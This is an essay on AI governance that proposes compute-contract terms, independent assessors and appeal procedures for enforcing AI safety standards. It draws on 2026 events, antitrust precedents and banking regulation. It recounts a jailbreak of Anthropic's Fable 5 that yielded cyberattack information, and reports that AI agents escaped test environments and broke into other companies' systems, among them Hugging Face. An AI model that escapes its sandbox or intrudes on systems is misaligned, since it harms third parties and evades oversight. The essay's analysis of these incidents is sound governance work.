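The June case began with an apparent weakness in the protections against misuse on Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the general public. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those protections removed, was available only to selected users. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information for cyberattacks (described in Constantin, 2026, *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered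 the government crackdown*). A Reuters source said Jassy was among several tech leaders who raised concerns that week, so the government may have heard about the problem from more than one company.

On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. In response, the company shut off both models for everyone but kept its older models available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

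Anthropic described the method of getting around its safeguard as narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence. The order puzzled even some supporters of export controls on AI. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California, called it "not well thought-out" and pointed out that it barred Anthropic's own Canadian and British employees from research, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026). The order also matched the danger poorly, because an American hacker could get around the safeguard as easily as a foreign one. Only Anthropic's decision to shut off access for everyone stopped both.

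In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic made several promises, described in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The company agreed to give officials its most advanced models to test before release and to assign research teams to work on the government's concerns. It also agreed to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards) and a shared plan for responding to them.

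Unlike the chip cases, this one ended with Anthropic making new commitments on how it tests and releases its models, which are AI safety standards in the full sense. But it made them to a government that had just taken its best models off the market, not in response to customers or suppliers leaving. The commitments are also voluntary, and a shared scale for rating jailbreaks will improve safety only if companies act on the scores.

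Anthropic could not offer its newest models normally for 18 days while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Customers could move their work to an older Claude model without changing developers, which probably limited the damage. But Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find all their software that used the suspended models and to prepare for similar orders. Customers who take such advice will find it easier to leave next time, as after Google's mistaken suspension of Railway.

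### Why Amazon went to the government

Amazon did not end its relationship with Anthropic. It could have refused to sell Fable 5 until Anthropic fixed the safeguard, but then it would have lost its commission while customers bought the model directly from Anthropic. A government order applied to every seller at once, so no competitor could take the business.

Amazon still took a risk by telling the government, because it could lose sales of Claude and had billions of dollars invested in Anthropic. That risk makes it more believable that Amazon was worried about the weakness. But Amazon also develops competing models and could benefit if customers lost confidence in Claude. Jassy may have wanted only a repair, not an order that took both models offline.

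Whatever the motive, the episode shows that a partner can help enforce a safety standard without refusing to do business with anyone. Amazon's researchers could test the finished model, and the government could stop its use. But developers may be less willing to give partners early access to their models if a partner's discovery can lead to a shutdown within days. The shared plan for handling jailbreaks could reduce that reluctance if it gives the developer a short period to fix a weakness before anyone else acts.

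### AI agents that broke into other systems

In the third event, the safety failures directly harmed other companies. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents had left test environments and entered other systems. The developers admitted these failures themselves, so nobody needed to test a model to discover them.

Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked, could have penalized OpenAI by removing the models that OpenAI publishes there for anyone to download. But this would have done little to OpenAI, which earns its money mainly from models it runs itself. OpenAI's compute providers and large business customers had far more influence, but the agents had not attacked most of them, and leaving OpenAI would have been expensive.

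Anthropic evidently kept its largest compute contracts. It still had its ten-year agreement with Amazon when it filed to sell shares in October. This does not prove that providers ignored the incidents, because they could have demanded tighter controls in private. It is unclear what customers, insurers and investors asked of either developer.

Insurers could be useful because they can react without dropping the developer. An insurer might charge more to cover damage by escaped agents, or refuse to cover it unless an outsider inspects the test environment. The developer would then have a financial reason to improve its security even if all its customers stayed.

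Partners also have to avoid punishing honesty. If a developer loses a large contract whenever it reports an escaped agent, it has a strong reason to hide the next escape. A partner that wants to know about failures would do better to react mildly when the developer reports one promptly and harshly when the developer conceals one.

### Legal scope, dependence and rivalry

Partners generally withdrew about as far as they thought the law required. Lockheed Martin dropped Claude when the government told it to, while Microsoft dropped only the military sales that its lawyers considered prohibited. The Fable 5 order applied to foreign users, and Anthropic itself extended it to everyone. After the agent incidents, partners received no comparable order to withdraw. A clear rule about which sales must stop will probably have much more effect than a vague warning that a developer is unsafe.

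The government's continued use of Anthropic's models made its threat to cut the company off less convincing. According to a Washington Post report cited by The Decoder, the military used Claude in its attack on Iran after Trump had ordered agencies to stop, and switching to other models would take about six months. By April, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model, while the Pentagon was still defending its designation of the company in court.

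Businesses had the same difficulty. Bret Greenstein, the chief AI officer at the consulting firm West Monroe, told Axios that nobody had expected Claude to be so hard to remove. Companies had built it into their software and daily work, so replacing it would have meant changing and retesting many tools. Lockheed Martin could leave easily because it had kept several providers. If partners want to make credible threats over safety, they need to have several providers before a crisis starts, although this costs more and gives each developer less reason to listen.

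Rivalry weakened Anthropic's ability to insist on limits, because OpenAI was ready to take the Pentagon's business. But it may also have helped expose the weakness in Fable 5, since a company that builds competing models has the experts to test a rival's product and a reason to look for faults. Because such a company also has a reason to exaggerate those faults, an independent tester could repeat the attack and judge how serious it was before a government or another partner acted on the warning.

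## Designing a scheme: standards, proof, penalties and legal limits

Today, a cloud company that wanted to punish a developer for breaching an AI safety standard would have to work out what counts as a breach, find someone trustworthy to confirm it, choose a penalty and perhaps defend that choice in court. A contract that settled these questions in advance would let the developer know what to expect and make the company more likely to act.

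### A standard that an outsider can check

Nobody could prove that a developer had broken a promise to "develop AI responsibly." An enforceable requirement would name specific tests and the model version they apply to, so an assessor could determine whether the developer had run them.

It is fairly easy to check what a developer did, such as whether it tested the version it released, but much harder to establish whether the model is dangerous. Experts may disagree about that even after weeks of testing. A sensible contract would therefore penalize a developer for skipping a test, but require more tests or better safeguards after a worrying result. Somebody would also have to update the list of tests as models improve.

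The assessor matters as much as the standard. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes how a developer could get a favorable report by hiring a firm that agrees to examine little or that helped design the controls it is judging. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an opinion article by an auditor, adds that careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Both writers work for firms that sell audits and might benefit from stricter rules on who may perform them. But the poor record of card-security assessors, whom merchants choose and pay, supports their argument.

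Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors. To test a remedy for this conflict of interest, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment in which some factories instead received a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a common fund. Engineers also repeated some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, although a test of a model's abilities is harder to repeat than a pollution measurement.

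### What a compute contract could require

Suppose a developer spends $50 million a month with a cloud company. In plain words, their contract could include these terms:

1. The developer runs the tests in the appendix on the exact version of any large model it plans to release.
2. An independent body assigns an assessor, who repeats some of the tests. The cloud company learns only whether the developer met each requirement.
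3. Any other company that trains or runs the model on a large scale for the developer must accept the same terms.
4. If the assessor reports a breach, the developer has ten working days to fix or dispute it. A second assessor examines every disputed finding.
5. After a confirmed breach, the developer loses its safety discount for a month, worth 20 percent of its bill. If it has not fixed the problem within 30 days, it cannot rent more chips. After 60 days, the cloud company stops running the model in question.
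6. The cloud company can end the contract only if the developer hides a breach or repeats one.
7. The developer can appeal to three people with no ties to either company, who must decide within 15 working days. Penalties wait until then.
8. If an assessor warns in writing that a model is likely to cause serious harm within days, the cloud company can suspend that model at once. The appeal panel reviews the suspension within three days.
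9. The independent body enters final findings in a record that other providers can read, along with the developer's reply. It removes an entry two years after the developer fixes the problem.
10. A developer that promptly reports an accidental breach keeps its discount.

The second term keeps a developer's test results away from cloud companies that build competing models. The third is a flow-down clause, which stops the developer from escaping the terms by moving the model to another provider. The clause applies only to large-scale work, so the developer would need to pass the terms on to a handful of companies rather than every small business that uses its model.

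The scheme uses a discount partly for legal reasons. American courts generally refuse to enforce contract terms meant to punish, so withdrawing a discount is probably safer than imposing a fine, though a judge could still treat the two alike. The cloud company keeps the extra money when it withdraws the discount, which is a good reason to let someone else decide whether there was a breach.

### One breach from start to finish

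On March 2, the developer finishes testing a new model and finds that it has little ability to hack. The developer then trains the model for three more weeks to improve its programming, and releases it on March 23 without repeating the tests.

Two days later, the assessor finds that the released file's fingerprint does not match that of the tested file, and reports a breach. The developer objects that the extra training made no important difference. A second assessor runs the hacking tests on both versions. The tested version breaks into one of 20 practice networks, and the released version breaks into six.

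The second assessor confirms the breach on April 8. The practice networks had weak defenses, so the assessor does not think serious harm is likely within days, and the model stays available. The developer appeals and loses on April 29. By then it has repeated the missing tests and added safeguards, so it loses $10 million in discounts but no computing power. Hospitals that use the model never lose service. Other cloud companies can read about the breach and may ask for more evidence before the developer's next release.

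A dishonest developer could give the assessor one model file and run another. To catch this, the assessor could run the same questions through the submitted model and the public service and compare the answers. But the contract would not help much if the appendix listed poor tests, or if the developer secretly trained a model in its own data center.

### Most alarms would be false

A cloud company has many more customers than a leading developer has models, so it might begin with a cheap automated check. Suppose that 10 of its 1,000 customers are breaking a safety standard. The check catches 90 percent of those in breach, which is nine customers, but it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 990, or about 50. The share of flagged customers who are really in breach is

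9 / (9 + 49.5) ≈ 0.15

About 85 percent of the customers the check flags have done nothing wrong, even though it is right about any given customer roughly 95 percent of the time. False alarms outnumber real ones because honest customers are so much more common than dishonest ones.

A second check helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes. The table assumes that it also catches 90 percent of real breaches.

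| Who is flagged | In breach | Honest | Share in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first check | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| After an independent second check | 8.1 | 2.5 | 77% |
| After a second check that repeats half the false alarms | 8.1 | 24.8 | 25% |

The contract has the second assessor examine the matter afresh, because an assessor who only reread the first one's paperwork would probably repeat many of the mistakes. The company needs to pay for this on only about 59 of its 1,000 customers. The drawback is that it misses about one more real breach.

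If a wrongful cut-off costs an honest customer $10 million, cutting off everyone the first check flagged would cost honest customers about $500 million in total. If the company sent a warning first, and answering it cost each customer $200,000, honest customers would spend about $10 million on answers. The company would still cut off two or three of them by mistake after the second check, which would cost them about $25 million. An appeal could reverse some of those mistakes.

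Setting a high threshold for computing power, so that the company checks fewer customers, would also make the alarms more reliable. If the company checked only its 40 largest AI customers and four of them were in breach, the first check would flag an average of 3.6 guilty customers and 1.8 honest ones, so two-thirds of the alarms would be real.

Small penalties can also deter as well as large ones, because companies are more willing to use them. Suppose the assessor detects 90 percent of breaches, and that a complete cut-off would cost the developer $1 billion. The cloud company would lose a great deal of income as well, so it cuts off only one in 100 developers caught in a first breach. The expected penalty is

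0.9 × 0.01 × $1 billion = $9 million

A $10 million discount that the developer loses every time has the same expected cost, since 0.9 × $10 million is $9 million. Neither would deter a developer that gained $30 million by releasing a model three weeks early, so the contract still needs harsher measures for breaches that a developer hides or repeats. Tying the discount to the size of the bill also avoids the weakness of the card networks' fixed fines, which hardly matter to the largest merchants.

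### Which existing rules could carry the scheme

Developers will soon have some outside audits anyway because of the White House accord of September 2026. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) says the accord has four main points and is less than 400 words long. The companies promised strong internal controls on cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and on models that might hack other systems "in unintended ways." They also agreed to bring in an independent outside auditor and have a board committee review the reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

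The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December. By December 31, 2026, each is to form a safety monitoring team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will aim to hold a board review by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

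The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, though President Trump called it "morally binding." As Desai notes, it also leaves open who may act as an auditor and what independence means. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest compute providers, did not sign the accord, although they attended the White House lunch where executives agreed to it. Google and Nvidia signed, but the accord covers their own controls, not checks on their customers.

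A cloud company's contract could turn a developer's voluntary promise to complete an audit into a legal duty to the cloud company. It could require the developer to finish the audit by a certain date and share the auditor's conclusion. The contract could similarly refer to the safety framework that a large developer publishes under California law.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring some companies in a supply chain to share information with one another. Developers of general-purpose models must give documentation on a model's abilities and limits to companies that build it into their products. This requirement has been binding since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the models are powerful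 enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The Act also requires a company that makes a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, to have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and technical help they will provide. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027. Its AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, and a compute contract could borrow those terms.

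Both duties mainly help the companies that build AI products. A cloud company that only rents out machines does not build the developer's model into a product, so the documentation duty gives it no right to any information. It would have to ask for that information in its contract.

Insurers can also impose conditions. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI harms from ordinary business liability policies. A developer that wants the cover back may have to accept testing. Desai mentions AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that involves retesting every three months. AIUC, the company behind it, also arranges insurance. If a developer breaks a condition in its policy, the insurer may refuse to pay. But a very rich developer can go without insurance, and no policy would cover the full cost of a catastrophe.

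| Source | Main duty | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Hire an outside auditor and set internal controls | No |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Inform companies that build on the model | Yes, with fines |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Agree in writing on information from suppliers | Not yet |
| Insurance policy | Meet the insurer's conditions | Only as a contract |

### When competitors may refuse together

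An American company may usually decide on its own whom to serve, as the Supreme Court recognized in a 1919 case about the soap maker Colgate. Competitors that agree to refuse the same customer face much more legal risk, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

A group of cloud companies could not expect to excuse a boycott under antitrust law simply by saying that it made AI safer. In the 1930s, a guild of dress designers refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of its members' designs. The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941 and said that the boycott would have been illegal even if copying were also illegal. In 1978, it rejected engineers' defense that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

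The scheme described here is uncomfortably close to an arrangement challenged in a 1961 case about gas heaters. Radiant Burners complained that a gas industry association had refused to approve its burner, and that the association's member gas companies would not supply gas for it. The company said the tests were not objective and that its competitors influenced them. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead. A developer that failed a safety assessment and then could not rent computing power might make the same complaint, especially if rival developers had helped write the tests.

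The law leaves room for private standards. In 1985, the Court said that a group's decision to exclude a company is not automatically illegal, and that judges should usually weigh its effects on competition. But it made an exception for groups that have market power or control something their competitors need. The largest compute providers might well fall under that exception.

Fair procedures make a private standard much easier to defend. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, recruited 230 people to join a standards association and vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the steel companies could be liable, but acknowledged that standards can benefit buyers when the process keeps companies with a financial interest from biasing the result. A 2004 law limits the damages that standards bodies may owe, provided they notify the authorities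 of their work, but it does not protect the companies that take part.

For AI, the safest arrangement is probably an open standards body whose members include researchers, customers and small developers as well as large companies. Each provider would decide separately whether to use the body's standard and how to respond to a breach. The shared record would contain safety findings and nothing about prices, capacity or business plans. The contract above could be a template, but providers would take a much bigger legal risk if they all agreed to apply its penalties.

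This caution weakens the scheme, because a developer is more likely to find a provider that will still take its business if providers decide separately. A law requiring providers to refuse certain models would avoid the problem, because they would be obeying the law rather than a private agreement.

### Officials who press companies to drop a client

The government could also try to enforce a safety standard informally, by telling a cloud company that it would be wise to drop a developer. The Supreme Court limited this kind of pressure in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024).

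According to the National Rifle Association, Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and suggested that she would go easier on their violations of insurance law if they stopped doing business with gun groups. She also wrote to banks and insurers, urging them to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA.

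All nine justices held that, if the NRA's account was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. An official may criticize a group and may enforce the law against its insurers, but may not threaten the insurers to punish the group's speech. The fact that some of the insurance had broken New York law did not change this. In 2025, a federal appeals court ruled that Vullo was still immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough in 2018.

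Under this ruling, an official could probably ask a cloud company to enforce its contract after an assessor confirmed that a developer had skipped its tests, because that complaint is about the developer's conduct. Hinting that the company's pending merger would go more smoothly if it dropped a customer who had criticized the government would be very different. The distinction is harder to draw when a developer's safety policy is also a public political position, as it was when the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A scheme could reduce the danger by requiring officials to make any request in writing and to name the rule they think the developer broke.

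### How bank supervisors gave up on reputation risk

Vullo's letters used an idea familiar to bankers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had listed reputation among nine kinds of risk in 1995. The OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) defines reputation risk as the risk that a bank's actions will harm the public's view of it for reasons unrelated to its financial or operational condition. Reputational contagion is the form of this risk that comes from serving a disreputable client.

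The idea became controversial after Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department campaign that began in 2013 and investigated banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. The campaign found some misconduct, and Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina paid $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud. But the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, had published a list of high-risk merchant types that included payday lenders and gun dealers, many of which operated lawfully. Critics accused regulators of pushing banks to drop whole industries that the regulators disliked. The FDIC withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department said in 2017 that the operation was over.

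In August 2025, President Trump signed an order against "politicized or unlawful debanking" that directed regulators to stop using reputation risk and to look for banks that had turned customers away over their politics, religion or lawful business. The OCC and the FDIC then made the change permanent in a rule that took effect on June 9, 2026. They may no longer criticize a bank over reputation risk or encourage it to close an account for that reason. The Federal Reserve had proposed a similar rule in February (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026), and in June it joined the other regulators in removing references to reputation risk from shared documents (Federal Reserve, *Agencies remove additional references to reputation risk*, 2026).

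Bank regulators' difficulties with reputation risk are relevant to any scheme based on blame. In the Federal Register (2026), the regulators admitted that they had never been able to explain clearly how a bank should measure the reputation risk of a client, and that supervisors could not reliably predict how the public would react. Once the OCC accounted for banks' ordinary examination scores, its ratings of reputation risk did not help predict which banks would fail.

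Some commenters on the rule objected that lost trust had brought down several banks in spring 2023. The regulators replied that customers had fled because they doubted those banks' finances, a concern the new definition does not cover. Another commenter opposed the use of reputation risk, warning that it gives powerful customers and investors an "economic heckler's veto" over whom a bank serves.

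The regulators were carrying out a presidential order, so they had a reason to emphasize the evidence against reputation risk. Their figures also concern bank failures and do not show whether fear of blame makes banks more careful about their clients. But the objection that reputation risk is hard to measure is serious, and it would also apply to a cloud company told to avoid customers that might embarrass it. The contract above avoids this problem by penalizing a skipped test, whatever the public thinks of the developer.

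The 2026 rule restricts regulators and leaves banks free to choose their clients, but banks still have reason to be careful. Compliance Week's *OCC report on ‘debanking’ at nine largest US banks* (2026) covers the OCC's finding that the largest banks it oversees had used reputation-risk policies to deny services because of people's views or lawful business. Experts interviewed for Compliance Week's *Banking experts see Trump’s fingerprints on OCC’s ‘debanking’ report* (2026) thought the OCC's report was politically motivated and said reputation risk is real. None of this applies directly to compute providers, but a provider that dropped a developer for vague reputational reasons could expect similar accusations.

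### Whether private companies should hold this power

Supporters can point out that private companies already have the power to cut off customers. Most cloud contracts let the provider suspend a customer for breaking its terms of use, and Google mistakenly suspended Railway without a hearing. A scheme with written tests, a second assessor and an appeal would limit a power that companies now use more or less as they like. Companies can act faster than governments. Mastercard cut off Pornhub six days after a newspaper column, whereas Ofcom's investigation of X was still open after nine months. A contract can also apply in countries that have no AI safety law.

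A strong reply from opponents is that companies do not owe a developer the protections that a government does. The First Amendment and the right to a fair hearing restrain American officials but generally not Amazon or Visa. A developer would have only the rights in its contract, and a small one may have to sign whatever the provider offers. Several of the companies in charge would also compete with the developer, and voters could not remove them for abusing the rules.

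A formal scheme could also make mistakes more damaging, because a wrong entry in the shared record could follow a developer from one provider to the next, as a MATCH listing can for a merchant. The contract's appeal process is therefore essential, and it must be quick enough to help a start-up that could run out of money in a few weeks.

Legislation and private enforcement can be combined. Congress could set the standard, approve the assessors and let developers appeal to a court, while cloud companies carried out the final decisions. The companies would still control access to the machines, but they would have much less say over who should lose it. The accord's signatories left this possibility open when they agreed that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." Some critics would rather not rely on private enforcement. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center,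 which studies the internet and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.
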